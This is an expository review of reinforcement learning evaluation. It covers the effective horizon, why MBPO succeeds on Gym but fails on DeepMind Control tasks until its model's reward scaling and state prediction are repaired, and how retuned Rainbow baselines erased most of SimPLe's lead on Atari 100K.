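Voelcker and colleagues argue that researchers should group environments by measurable properties instead of intuitive labels such as "Hopper". They want properties that researchers can compute in any benchmark and test for relevance to the problems of interest. They warn that these properties may be hard to separate. For example, an agent that learns from images may seem to explore badly when its real difficulty is interpreting the images.

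Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) introduced the effective horizon in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* to explain why standard algorithms succeed in some environments and fail in others. They assembled 155 environments from Atari, Procgen and a set of grid mazes called MiniGrid, shortening some episodes so that a program could list every possible state. They then calculated the value of each action if the agent acted at random from then on. In 104 environments, an agent could act optimally by always choosing the action with the highest value. PPO found an optimal policy in 80 of these 104 environments (77%), but in only 15 of the other 51 (29%).

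The effective horizon extends this idea to environments where the agent has to look further ahead. It is based on a simple procedure for choosing an action:

1. Try every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the end of the episode. Do this m times and average the returns.
3. Choose the first action of the sequence with the highest average.

If there are A possible actions, the effective horizon is

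H = k + log_A(m)

where k and m are chosen to make H as small as possible while still giving at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. For example, if there are two actions and the best choice is k = 1 and m = 32, then H = 1 + 5 = 6. Over an episode of T steps, the procedure needs T² × A^H steps of experience in total, so with two actions each extra unit of H doubles the amount of training.

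If only one exact sequence of T actions earns a reward, random play will almost never find it, and H is about as large as T. If each correct action instead earns a reward of 1 immediately, a few random trials are enough to identify it, and H stays small even in long episodes. Real tasks can be much easier than the worst case. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. PPO and DQN each solved this task in under 1.5 million steps, while the worst case for a task of that length is about 10²⁵ steps.

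Across the environments that each algorithm solved, the amount of training predicted from H had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the amount PPO needed and 0.74 with the amount DQN needed. Laidlaw and colleagues also made 77 versions of the MiniGrid tasks with denser rewards but the same optimal policies. For these versions, the predicted change in training time correlated less strongly with the actual change, at 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

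The same reasoning suggests why DMC's Hopper is harder. In Gym, random play from an upright position earns some reward, and it earns more after a good action than after a bad one. When the robot is on the ground in DMC, random play earns almost nothing whichever action came first, so the agent can hardly tell good actions from bad ones. Researchers can't calculate H for either Hopper with the 2023 definition, because it covers only deterministic environments with a limited set of actions and the calculation needs a complete table of states. The Hopper's torques and positions vary continuously. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends the analysis to environments with randomness.

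Even if researchers could calculate H for any environment, it might not help much in predicting how algorithms rank. H describes how hard an environment is for model-free algorithms that explore at random, and it has the same value for all of them. It can't explain by itself why, in the data of Laidlaw and colleagues, DQN solved 24 environments that PPO didn't, while PPO solved only two that DQN didn't. To predict a reversal like the one between the two Hoppers, researchers would also have to measure properties that affect some algorithms more than others, such as how hard it is for a learned model to predict the robot's movements.

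## Model-based policy optimization: gains on six Gym tasks, failures on DeepMind tasks

The Hopper experiment left open whether MBPO also fails on other DMC robots. In *Stealing That Free Lunch*, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025) tested MBPO on 15 DMC tasks. It learned nothing on six of them, although it matched or beat SAC on all six Gym tasks they tried. They called the gap between the suites fundamental, but in October 2025 they closed much of it with two small changes to what MBPO's model learns to predict.

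### How MBPO works

Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which builds on SAC.

SAC consists of an actor (the policy) and a critic (the value estimates). Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed it to succeed at a task while acting as randomly as possible. At every step the agent tries to maximise

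reward + α × entropy

where entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its choices, and the temperature α sets how much this counts. The randomness keeps the agent exploring. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil used the version from *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), with a temperature that adjusts itself during training.

The critic learns from stored transitions, each of which records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. It moves its estimate for that state and action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The transition may come from a much older version of the policy, and it may equally well come from a model's prediction, because the update is the same either way. MBPO takes advantage of this as follows:

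1. The agent acts in the real environment and stores each transition.
2. At regular intervals, the algorithm trains an ensemble of neural networks on the stored transitions. Given a state and an action, each network predicts the next state and the reward. It gives a mean and a variance for every quantity. The networks train on different random samples of the data, so they tend to disagree where data is scarce.
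3. The algorithm draws real states from the store. From each one, the current policy picks an action, a randomly chosen network predicts the result, and this repeats for k steps. Such a sequence of invented transitions is called a rollout.
4. SAC updates its actor and critic many times on data that is mostly invented.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's version retrains seven networks after every 250 real steps. For each real step, it runs 400 one-step rollouts and 20 SAC updates, and each update uses a batch of 256 transitions, 95% of them generated by the networks. SAC therefore processes 5,120 transitions for every real step, about 4,860 of them generated.

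Without model-generated data, MBPO is simply SAC, so comparing the two under identical settings should isolate what the model contributes. In their 2025 comparison, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil write that SAC makes one update per real step and MBPO makes 20, but their hyperparameter table lists 20 for both. If SAC made only one, the two algorithms also differed in how much they trained on each step's data.

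### Why the rollouts are short

A learned model makes small errors, and these compound when the model predicts from its own predictions. Janner and colleagues tried to work out how far a policy trained in the model could fall short in the real environment. Their answer uses two quantities. One is ε_π, the largest difference between the current policy's choices and those of the older policy that collected the data. The other is ε_m, the error of the model's predictions for the states that the current policy visits. With rollouts of k steps, the real return is at least the return under the rollout scheme minus a penalty. After some simplification, the penalty is proportional to

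γ^k × ε_π / (1 − γ) + k × ε_m

Longer rollouts shrink the first term, because the policy learns more from its own behaviour and less from its predecessor's, but they increase the second term, because the model has more chances to be wrong. Going from k to k + 1 steps reduces the penalty only if ε_m is less than γ^k × ε_π. Using the model at all is therefore worthwhile only if its error is smaller than the change in the policy.

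The best rollout length under the formula is sensitive to the model's error. In an invented example with γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.1, the best length is 23 steps when the error is 0.08, but zero when the error is 0.12, so the model is not used.

Nobody can measure ε_m in advance, since the model has only seen data from older policies. When Janner and colleagues assumed the worst case for how much the error grows as the policy changes, the best rollout length was always zero. They then measured the growth and found it slower than the worst case, and slower still when the model had more data. This justified short rollouts in practice, but the case for MBPO still depends on how predictable the environment is, so it may not carry over from one suite to another.

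### The claims from 2019

Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on six Gym tasks: balancing an inverted pendulum and moving a half-cheetah, a hopper, a two-legged walker, a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. They ran five seeds and compared MBPO with two model-free algorithms, SAC and PPO, and three model-based ones. They reported that MBPO learned substantially faster than the earlier algorithms and eventually performed about as well as the best model-free ones. On Ant, MBPO did as well after 300,000 steps as SAC did after 3 million, and on Hopper, MBPO learned to hop from the equivalent of 14 minutes of experience.

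This test was in some respects harder than those in several earlier model-based studies, which had shortened the episodes to make prediction easier. Janner and colleagues kept the standard 1,000 steps. They also checked whether MBPO learned faster merely because it makes more updates per environment step. On the Hopper task, SAC improved only marginally when given as many updates but no model-generated data. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit of longer ones.

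However, they ran these checks on Gym's Hopper, and they varied hyperparameters between the six tasks, including the rollout length, the size of the networks and the number of updates. The study showed that MBPO could do very well on each task with suitable settings, but it included no evidence from another suite.

MBPO impressed reviewers and other researchers. The NeurIPS review of *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) cites "strong empirical results" and calls it a strong paper overall. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil counted about 1,000 citations by late 2024, and many later algorithms build on MBPO. Another group repeated the work for a reproducibility challenge. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still describes the line of work that led to MBPO as the modern form of Dyna, the 1990 design that gave Dyna-style methods their name. Yet Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only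 two studies that reported running MBPO on DMC, and only the Hopper study had noticed a problem.

Long running times probably helped keep the problem hidden. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil estimated that the original code would need about 104 days on one graphics processor to run six DMC tasks with six seeds for 500,000 steps each. They rewrote it so the same experiment took about four days.

### Fifteen tasks from the other suite

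Barkley and Fridovich-Keil checked their new code on the six Gym tasks, with six seeds each. MBPO with one-step rollouts learned as quickly as the original version with longer ones, and it beat SAC. They then ran the same code with the same hyperparameters on 15 of the harder DMC tasks. On six of these, MBPO never improved on its initial random policy, while SAC began to learn at once. On the other nine, MBPO learned more slowly than SAC or at roughly the same speed.

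Their later work lists seven tasks without improvement: standing, walking and running with a humanoid, walking and running with a quadruped, and standing and hopping with the Hopper. Several have close counterparts in Gym. MBPO learned to control Gym's humanoid, for example, but could not get DMC's to stand.

The 2025 paper concludes that model-generated data consistently harms sample efficiency on all 15 DMC tasks, which is somewhat stronger than these results support, since MBPO matched SAC on some of those tasks. MBPO also did fairly well on DMC's walker, so the absence of early termination can't explain all the failures.

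Barkley and Fridovich-Keil repeated the experiment with ALM (Aligned Latent Models), the other model-based method from the Hopper study, because the first algorithm might have failed due to a flaw of its own. ALM's published code builds on DDPG, an older actor-critic algorithm, rather than on SAC. DDPG's policy always picks the same action in a given state, and DDPG explores by adding random noise to that action.

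In *Simplifying Model-based RL*, Ghugare, Bharadhwaj and colleagues (2022) train ALM's policy, its model and the encoder that compresses each state on a single objective, which they prove is a lower bound on the expected return. The objective adds up the predicted rewards and subtracts a penalty wherever the model's prediction differs from what the encoder would produce from the real next state. This encourages the policy to stay where the model is accurate and the encoder to keep information that is both useful and predictable. Ghugare and colleagues reported that ALM matched or improved on the sample efficiency of the best earlier methods and reached SAC's performance in about half the computing time.

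ALM also failed on the six DMC tasks where MBPO had failed. It performed well when Barkley and Fridovich-Keil removed the invented data from the actor's training, leaving only real transitions, and kept the other settings unchanged. MBPO and ALM use different models, policies and ways of exploring, but both had done well in Gym, and both learned better on these DMC tasks without the invented data. That made a bug or an unlucky design choice in MBPO a less likely explanation.

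### The search for a cause

The most obvious suspect was the model. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil measured its error on the stored transitions, which are the data it trained on:

percent error = 100 × (size of the error) / (size of the true value)

The "value" is a vector containing the next state and the reward, and its size is its Euclidean length. The error settled well below 25% in all six Gym tasks, above 25% in the failing humanoid and quadruped tasks, and above 100% in the Hopper tasks. A model that always predicted zero would have an error of exactly 100%, so the Hopper model did worse than that on its own training data.

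The researchers also varied the share of model-generated data. On two of the failing tasks, Hopper Stand and Humanoid Stand, returns fell as that share rose. On Humanoid Stand, even a small share reduced returns severely.

Next they searched for better hyperparameters, trying 174 settings of the model and its training, including wider networks, other learning rates and more frequent retraining. No setting worked consistently in 441 runs on the same two standing tasks. One run briefly reached a return of 93 on Hopper Stand before collapsing, whereas SAC averages about 300 after the same 50,000 steps. Some settings reduced the model's error but did not improve the policy.

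### A perfect model

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then asked whether MBPO would beat SAC on DMC if its model made no errors. They modified the DMC simulator so it could start from any stored state and used it in place of the learned model, which made the "invented" transitions accurate.

They tested this version on six tasks, some of which MBPO had handled reasonably well before. It made progress on tasks where MBPO had made none with the learned model, which confirms that prediction errors were hurting performance. But on four of the six tasks it did not consistently learn faster than SAC, although MBPO had done so in Gym with an imperfect model.

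This was the best evidence that something other than the model was wrong. But Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested a perfect model only within the default version of MBPO, keeping its 95% share of model-generated data and its many updates. Some other way of using true transitions might still have beaten SAC.

### Repairs to the critic and the networks

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also found that MBPO's critic greatly underestimated the return or predicted almost none on most of the failing tasks, though it overestimated the return on the quadruped tasks. Underestimation is harder to correct than overestimation because the agent has no reason to try actions from which it expects no return. The critic underestimated returns much less with the perfect model, so the learned model's errors were probably the main cause.

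Layer normalization, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside a neural network, can keep a critic's estimates within reasonable bounds. When Barkley and Fridovich-Keil added it to MBPO's critic, the estimates improved, but MBPO still didn't consistently beat SAC.

They also considered loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes less able to learn new things after long training. The usual remedy is to reset the network to random weights at intervals and let it relearn from the stored data. Resetting the model every 20,000 steps made no difference. Resetting the actor, the critic and the temperature helped on three tasks. MBPO then beat ordinary SAC by a large margin on both quadruped tasks, and it improved on Humanoid Walk but stayed behind SAC. It still learned nothing on the other tasks.

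But SAC can use the same resets, and with them it did significantly better than MBPO with resets on most tasks. Without this comparison, the quadruped results might have seemed to show that the learned model helped.

### No free lunch

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil asked in their introduction whether the gap was fundamental or whether modern techniques could fix it, and answered "yes they are fundamental, and no we cannot." They did not extend this conclusion to every Dyna-style method, noting that DreamerV3, which also trains its policy on imagined experience, does very well on DMC. They also said they were not disputing the theory behind Dyna.

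Their title refers to the "no free lunch" theorem. They describe it informally as the result that no optimisation algorithm can be the best on every possible problem, and take it to imply that a reinforcement learning algorithm's performance will vary with the environment. In their experiments, model-generated data raised returns in Gym and lowered them on DMC.

The theorem is of little help in this case because it covers all possible problems, including ones with no regularity for an algorithm to learn, whereas Gym and DMC contain similar robots that obey the same physics. We can't infer from it whether a gain on one suite requires a loss on the other.

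Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also answered the objection that a poor model, rather than the Dyna approach, might be causing the failures. They replied that the two are inseparable, because a method that trains on a model's predictions depends on how good the model is. This reply is good for deciding whether to use MBPO as published, but weaker for deciding whether training on model-generated data can work on DMC, because someone might build a better model.

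### Predicting the reward on the wrong scale

In an October 2025 follow-up, since revised, the two researchers traced much of the collapse to two choices in how MBPO's model learns. They had not varied either choice in their 441 runs.

One choice was to have each network predict the reward and the changes in the state together, without putting them on a common scale. Training reduces the network's total error, so a quantity that varies little has little influence on what the network learns. DMC's rewards always lie between 0 and 1, while some parts of the state can change by much more in a single step.

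The following numbers are invented, and the calculation is a simplification. Suppose the model predicts only two things, the change in one joint's velocity, with a standard deviation of 5, and the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Suppose also that training minimises the sum of the squared errors. A model that always predicts the average of each has an expected error of 5² + 0.1² = 25.01. It can improve in two ways:

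| Improvement | Reduction in error, original scale | Reduction in error, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the reward perfectly | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Make the velocity errors 1% smaller | 0.50 | 0.02 |

On the original scale, a 1% improvement on the velocity is worth 50 times as much as learning the reward perfectly. A network with limited capacity and training time will work on the velocity. Rescaling divides each quantity by its standard deviation, and then learning the reward is worth 50 times as much as the 1% improvement. (MBPO's networks also predict variances, which alters the weighting, so the real imbalance is not this simple.)

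Bad reward predictions do a lot of damage because SAC trains mostly on data generated by the model. Suppose a good policy earns 0.5 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, its value is 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50. If the model predicts a reward of 0 for every transition and generates 95% of the data, the average reward in the data falls to 0.025 and the critic's estimate to about 2.5. Worse, the predicted rewards are the same for every action, so SAC can't learn from them which actions are good. The follow-up found this pattern on DMC, where the model failed to learn the reward and the critic then underestimated the return.

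The percent error from the first paper could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measures the state and the reward as a single vector. A model that gets a small reward entirely wrong can still have a low error. This may also be why some settings in the hyperparameter search reduced the measured error without improving the policy.

### Predicting changes instead of states

The other choice was to have MBPO's model predict the difference between the next state and the current one, then add it to the current state. Engineers often do this because "no change" is already a good first guess when little happens in one step.

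Predicting the next state and predicting the change in state are equivalent in principle, because the model receives the current state as an input, but one may be harder for a network to learn. If a quantity has variance σ² and its values at successive steps have correlation ρ, the change between steps has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). The change therefore varies much less than the quantity itself when the quantity moves slowly (0.2σ² at ρ = 0.9) and more when it swings quickly (1.6σ² at ρ = 0.2). This may partly explain the failures on DMC.

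On Humanoid Stand, the two researchers found that when the model predicted changes in state, its networks gave large variances, so the transitions it generated were very noisy. Predicting the next state directly, with rescaling, greatly reduced the variance, and the policy began to improve steadily.

### Testing the two changes separately

The follow-up's repaired algorithm, FTFL, rescales the rewards and the next states separately, using their means and standard deviations in the stored data, and predicts the next state directly. The rest of MBPO stays the same.

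To find out whether both changes were necessary, the two researchers ran all four combinations on the seven failing tasks, with three seeds each:

| The model predicts | Without rescaling | With rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| The change in state | Near random (the original MBPO) | Small improvement, but returns stay low |
| The next state | Near random | High returns on five of the seven tasks |

Neither change was enough alone. Someone who had tried only direct prediction would have seen almost no benefit and might have dropped the idea.

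In the main comparison, which used six seeds, FTFL did better than SAC on all three humanoid tasks and both quadruped tasks. It matched the original MBPO on all six Gym tasks, so the repair helped on the DeepMind tasks without hurting performance on Gym.

Doubling the width of the model's networks further improved the results on the humanoid tasks. The large hyperparameter search done earlier had found no benefit from the same wider networks on Humanoid Stand, but it had tested only models with the two flaws.

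The follow-up mainly compares the repaired MBPO with ordinary SAC, which is not a very strong baseline on every task. Even without the repair, MBPO with resets had beaten SAC on both quadruped tasks. The two researchers also developed the repair by studying the tasks on which they then reported its success, which leaves some room for environment overfitting. The Gym results are a useful check against this, but they can only show that the repair does no harm on tasks MBPO could already learn.

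### The Hopper tasks

FTFL still fails on Hopper Stand and Hopper Hop. On both tasks, the reward predictions no longer collapse and the model's variance is lower, but the policy stops improving early.

Part of the reason seems to be that DMC's Hopper observes the force of contact with the ground, which jumps abruptly when the foot lands or lifts off. MBPO's networks describe each prediction with a bell curve, which suits quantities that vary smoothly around one likely value. If a reading were equally likely to be 0 or 4, for example, the best-fitting bell curve would peak at 2, a reading that never occurs, and the policy would then train on physically impossible states.

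When the two researchers removed the contact readings from the observations, FTFL matched SAC on Hopper Stand but not on Hopper Hop, so the sensor accounts for only part of the problem. This fits the earlier test, where MBPO did worse than SAC on the Hopper even with a perfect model, which by definition predicts contact forces correctly.

The study that first reported MBPO's poor performance on DMC used Hopper Hop, one of the two tasks that the repair does not fix. Anyone who had tested the repair on Hopper Hop alone would have concluded that it didn't work.

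### Algorithms that inherited the flaws

Researchers who extended MBPO usually kept its model and changed how the algorithm uses it. Many tried to identify which of the model's predictions are reliable. The follow-up tested two algorithms that do this, M2AC and MACURA, on DMC tasks where MBPO's performance collapses.

Both M2AC and MACURA measure how much the networks in the ensemble disagree. In the version tested, M2AC generates ten invented transitions at a time and keeps the five with the least disagreement. It also lowers their predicted rewards in proportion to the disagreement that remains. MACURA discards every transition whose disagreement exceeds a threshold, so it can reject all the invented data.

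Neither algorithm learned successfully on the failing tasks despite these safeguards against a bad model, probably because disagreement between the networks reveals only some kinds of error. If all seven networks fail to learn the reward for the same reason, they will all predict a reward near zero and therefore agree. MACURA compares only the networks' predictions of the next state, so it can't detect a bad reward prediction. M2AC's penalty further lowers rewards that are already too low.

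Both algorithms went from failure to success when the two researchers gave them FTFL's model and left everything else, including their filters, unchanged. The test was fairly limited because it used one-step rollouts, whereas both algorithms were designed for longer ones, and because the researchers did not tune either algorithm extensively. MACURA's threshold depends on a factor that its designers set between 0.3 and 30 in different environments, and the follow-up used 5, the value for Gym's humanoid.

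### How the same suite misled admirers and critics

In Gym, the two flaws did little harm. A good policy for Gym's Hopper gets a reward of about 3.5 per step, several times the maximum in any DMC task, so the reward had more weight in the model's training. Predicting changes in the state also worked well enough there. Researchers therefore had no reason to examine either choice. Both became part of the standard code and were copied into later algorithms.

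There was good evidence that MBPO learned faster than SAC on six Gym tasks. Its supporters were wrong to attribute this to the method alone, because it also depended on the scale of Gym's rewards and on how Gym's robots move. Running more seeds on the same tasks would not have revealed this dependence, and the reproducibility study did not reveal it either.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil tested MBPO on a second suite, which its supporters had not done. By then, the standard version of MBPO was the one that had succeeded in Gym, and it had both flaws. When they removed the model-generated data, the algorithm recovered, and they concluded that this data had caused the failures. They were right, but their experiment could not show whether the problem was training on a model's predictions in general or two details of how this model made them. ALM's similar failure made the first explanation more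 persuasive, but the two algorithms may have failed for different reasons. The follow-up's explanation concerns MBPO's model and may not apply to ALM, which predicts compressed states.

The follow-up is much less pessimistic than the earlier work. Its abstract describes the two changes as a minimal repair, and the two researchers conclude that the idea behind MBPO is sound once the implementation suits the environment. The word "fundamental" was too strong for at least five of the seven failures. The question is still open for the two Hopper tasks, because nobody has shown whether any further change would let MBPO learn them.

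## Atari with little data: a 26-game test and the claim for learned models

In the same year as MBPO, *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) reported that a model-based agent called SimPLe needed much less play than the best model-free algorithms to learn most of 26 Atari games. But SimPLe's main model-free competitor, Rainbow, had settings meant for far more data. When two replies gave Rainbow better settings, most of SimPLe's lead disappeared. The paper's test, which researchers call Atari 100K, became a standard measure of sample efficiency.

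### SimPLe and the limit of 100,000 interactions

In Atari 100K, an agent may take 100,000 actions in each game, which is slightly less than two hours of play at four frames per action. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) notes that the professional tester who set the human reference scores had about the same amount of practice. Rainbow's designers trained it on 200 million frames per game, 500 times the Atari 100K limit.

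SimPLe uses its small budget to learn a simulation of the game:

1. The agent plays the real game for 6,400 steps, at random the first time.
2. A neural network learns from the recorded play to predict the next frame and the reward, given the last four frames and an action.
3. PPO trains the policy inside this simulation. Each stretch of simulated play starts from a recorded frame and lasts only about 50 steps, because the prediction errors compound.
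4. The agent plays another 6,400 real steps with the new policy, and the cycle repeats, 15 times in all.

The policy takes 15.2 million simulated steps in total, about 150 for every real one.

Kaiser and colleagues measured how many interactions Rainbow needed to match SimPLe's score. Rainbow needed at least twice as many as SimPLe on more than half of the games, and more than ten times as many on Freeway. When both had 100,000 interactions, SimPLe scored higher on 20 of the 26 games.

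They did tune Rainbow, but on a single game, Pong, and for 1 million interactions. With the settings they picked, Rainbow updated its network only once every four steps and didn't start learning until it had stored 20,000 steps, a fifth of the budget in the actual test. On Pong, this version averaged −19.5 after 100,000 interactions, barely better than random play (−20.4), but 19.9 after 500,000. Results at 1 million interactions are weak evidence of which settings would have learned fastest in the first 100,000.

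### The choice of games

Kaiser and colleagues write that they selected games that existing model-free algorithms can solve. A footnote gives the more exact rule. They kept the games on which either SimPLe or Rainbow got better than random results within 100,000 interactions. Their tables contain scores for 36 games, so they left out ten: Asteroids, Atlantis, Beam Rider, Bowling, Fishing Derby, Gravitar, Ice Hockey, Name This Game, River Raid and Yars' Revenge. (Name This Game alone forms the one-game version of Atari-5.)

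Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, calls this selection bias, because the suite depends on the results of two algorithms, SimPLe and Rainbow. A game that a third algorithm could learn quickly would be left out if both failed on it. Atlantis may be an example. PPO averaged about 34,300 there after 100,000 interactions, above the human reference score of 29,000, while SimPLe and Rainbow were much closer to random play.

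The rule doesn't seem to have favoured SimPLe over Rainbow, though. SimPLe scored higher than Rainbow on seven of the ten omitted games, a similar proportion to the other 26, although many of these scores were close to random. The choice of games had a clearer effect on difficulty. Schwarzer and colleagues tested their own agent, BBF, on 29 Atari games outside the suite and found them significantly harder than the 26. DQN also did worse on them, and most of BBF's design choices helped even more there than on the original games. For BBF, at least, the selection raised the scores without exaggerating the algorithm's improvements.

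### Rainbow with settings for a small budget

In the first reply, *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) pointed out that Rainbow already has something like a model, since it stores past transitions and trains on them repeatedly, which is called experience replay. When a learned model predicts the result of an action that the agent took in a state it visited, it can at best reproduce the stored transition. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore expected replay to do at least as well as a model that only generates transitions from observed states.

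This argument doesn't fit SimPLe exactly. SimPLe's simulated play continues for 50 steps, so it can include actions the agent never tried and states it never reached. But the argument was still a good reason to check whether Rainbow could do better.

Van Hasselt and colleagues changed Rainbow to update its network at every step, start learning after 1,600 steps, and add up rewards over 20 steps instead of 3 when estimating values. They also gave it a smaller network and a higher learning rate, but did not try to find the best settings. This version matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 interactions and was about 25% above it after 100,000. By their count, it scored higher than SimPLe on 17 of the 26 games, though their table of scores shows 16.

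Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, went further and gave Rainbow eight updates per step, 32 times the usual number. Kielak argued that simulated experience can't contain more information about the game than the real data behind it, but lets an agent make many more updates, so a fair comparison should allow the model-free agent extra updates too. The resulting agent, OTRainbow, beat SimPLe on 13 games and lost on 13. On Freeway, the game where SimPLe had looked most impressive, OTRainbow averaged 25 and SimPLe 16.7. OTRainbow also finished training within a day, while SimPLe took more than three weeks.

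Kaiser and colleagues accepted in a later version of their paper that the retuned agents were on a par with SimPLe. They noted that the first reply had used scores from their original preprint, which they had since improved. The following table uses the later SimPLe scores throughout, with random play at 0% and the human reference at 100%:

| Version of Rainbow | Games won, SimPLe–Rainbow | Median, SimPLe / Rainbow | Mean, SimPLe / Rainbow |
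|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser and colleagues | 20–6 | 10% / 2% | 37% / 11% |
| Van Hasselt and colleagues | 13–13 | 13% / 16% | 33% / 29% |
| Kielak | 13–13 | 10% / 20% | 37% / 29% |

SimPLe's figures differ between the rows because the middle row uses different reference scores. After retuning, Rainbow matched SimPLe on the number of games and overtook it on the median. SimPLe kept a small lead on the mean, largely because of a few games. In the last row, for example, it reached 197% on Crazy Climber and 188% on Boxing, compared with 50% and 55% for OTRainbow.

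Kielak attributes the improvement entirely to the extra updates, but the experiment can't establish that, because OTRainbow also reduces its random exploration sooner. Van Hasselt and colleagues tested the changes separately, and their results partly support Kielak's explanation. Going back to one update every four steps hurt their Rainbow more than changing the number of reward steps did. But extra updates don't explain every model-based gain. On Gym's Hopper, Janner and colleagues gave SAC as many updates as MBPO, and SAC improved only marginally.

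### Why a ranking can depend on the budget

SimPLe's advantage also depended on having little data. Kaiser and colleagues found that it did almost as well with 50,000 interactions as with 100,000, but with 500,000 it only matched PPO.

Korkmaz argues that such changes in ranking are a general problem. Researchers who trained algorithms on little data usually compared them with Rainbow or its relatives, because these had done best with 200 million frames. They assumed, without testing it, that the best algorithm with a lot of data would also be the strongest with little.

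Korkmaz supports this criticism with a theorem about regret. Over K episodes of training, an algorithm's regret is the total return it loses by not following the optimal policy from the start. The theorem covers algorithms that estimate the value of an action as a weighted sum of d fixed features. A larger d means more capacity, but also more weights to learn. Even the best weights may not represent the values exactly, and a quantity I, the inherent Bellman error, measures how far they fall short. Earlier work by Zanette and colleagues showed that the lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee in this setting is roughly proportional to

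d√K + √d × I × K

The first term comes from learning the weights, and the second comes from the remaining approximation error. The second grows faster with K, so capacity matters more in long training runs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model has d = 4 and I = 0.05, and a large one has d = 25 and I = 0.002. Their regrets are then 4√K + 0.1K and 25√K + 0.01K:

| Episodes | Small model | Large model |
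|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,400 | 2,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 104,000 | 35,000 |

The small model is better up to about 54,000 episodes, and the large one is better after that.

Theorem 3.2 in Korkmaz generalises this example. Take a large model with d features and a smaller one with d^(1−ε/2) features, where ε is any positive number. The theorem states that there are approximation errors, larger for the small model, and two thresholds for K with the following property. Below the lower threshold, the small model has the better guarantee, by a factor of at least its number of features to the power ε/2. Above the higher threshold, the large model has the better guarantee, by a factor of at least d^ε. (Both factors leave out logarithmic terms.)

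The theorem's setting differs considerably from Atari. The theorem assumes fixed features, whereas a deep network learns its own. It bounds regret, which counts every mistake made during training, but Atari 100K scores the agent at the end of training. The guarantees also concern the worst environment in a class, and the hardest environment for the large model may not be the hardest for the small one. The lower bound in the proof requires at least about d² episodes, so it doesn't cover the smallest budgets.

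Korkmaz concludes that performance with unlimited data carries no relevant information about performance with little data. This claim is much stronger than the theorem, which proves that a ranking can reverse but not that it usually does.

### Seven algorithms with 100,000 interactions

Korkmaz also ran seven algorithms from the DQN family, both on Atari 100K and with 200 million frames. Three of them (C51, QRDQN and IQN) learn the whole distribution of returns that may follow an action instead of just the average, and Korkmaz treats them as higher-capacity models. The dueling algorithm, from 2016, estimates separately how good a state is and how much better one action is than another. The normalised scores on Atari 100K were:

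| Algorithm | Median | Mean | 20th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling | 0.230 | 0.292 | 0.076 |
| C51 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.027 |
| Double DQN | 0.092 | 0.317 | 0.034 |
| Prioritised replay | 0.084 | 0.279 | 0.027 |
| QRDQN | 0.082 | 0.217 | 0.019 |
| IQN | 0.053 | 0.205 | 0.009 |
| DQN | 0.048 | 0.154 | 0.003 |

Algorithms that learn distributions were the strongest with 200 million frames, but here dueling had more than twice the median of any of them. IQN, which was slightly ahead of Rainbow in the data behind Atari-5, came second to last. Dueling's lead depends on using the median, however, since Double DQN and C51 had higher means.

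The hyperparameters may also have helped dueling. Korkmaz took them from the paper on DrQ, an algorithm that trains a dueling network on randomly altered copies of the game images. Settings that suit DrQ probably suit plain dueling better than they suit IQN.

DrQ is also Korkmaz's main example of a misleading baseline. Its designers reported an 82% improvement over the retuned Rainbow of van Hasselt and colleagues, but they didn't compare it with the dueling algorithm it was built on. Korkmaz found that DrQ's published score was only 11% higher than dueling's. When Agarwal and colleagues reran DrQ for their statistical re-analysis of Atari 100K, it scored lower, and dueling beat that score by 15%. On this evidence, the image alterations added little or nothing.

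These experiments are good evidence that an algorithm's rank with a large budget poorly predicts its rank with a small one. The evidence that capacity is the cause is weaker. Rainbow learns distributions too, yet retuning raised its median from about 2% to between 16% and 20%. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that BBF also learns distributions. BBF uses a much larger network than any of the seven, and its median on Atari 100K is 91.7%, about four times dueling's.

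A larger network can still hurt performance when data is scarce. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) made BBF's network five times wider, and its IQM fell from 0.84 to 0.72. But Schwarzer and colleagues had found that BBF benefits from a network four times the standard width, while its predecessor, SR-SPR, did best at one or two times the standard width. How much capacity an algorithm can use with 100,000 interactions evidently depends on the rest of its design, including how it prevents overfitting.

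### The budget as part of the test

A benchmark therefore fixes a training budget as well as a set of tasks. The difference between two algorithms in environment E, written D(E) above, is really D(E, N), where N is the number of interactions. A win at N = 100,000 supports a claim about N = 50 million only if there is reason to think the ranking is the same at both budgets.

Some rankings are stable over a wide range of training budgets. Schwarzer and colleagues trained BBF, SR-SPR and a related older algorithm, SPR, for 1 million steps on 55 games. SR-SPR's lead over SPR faded, but BBF stayed ahead of both. The longer run took only 2.5 times as much compute as a standard BBF run of 100,000 steps, because it used fewer updates per step. Unlike a single score at 100,000 steps, a learning curve shows whether a ranking changes with the budget.

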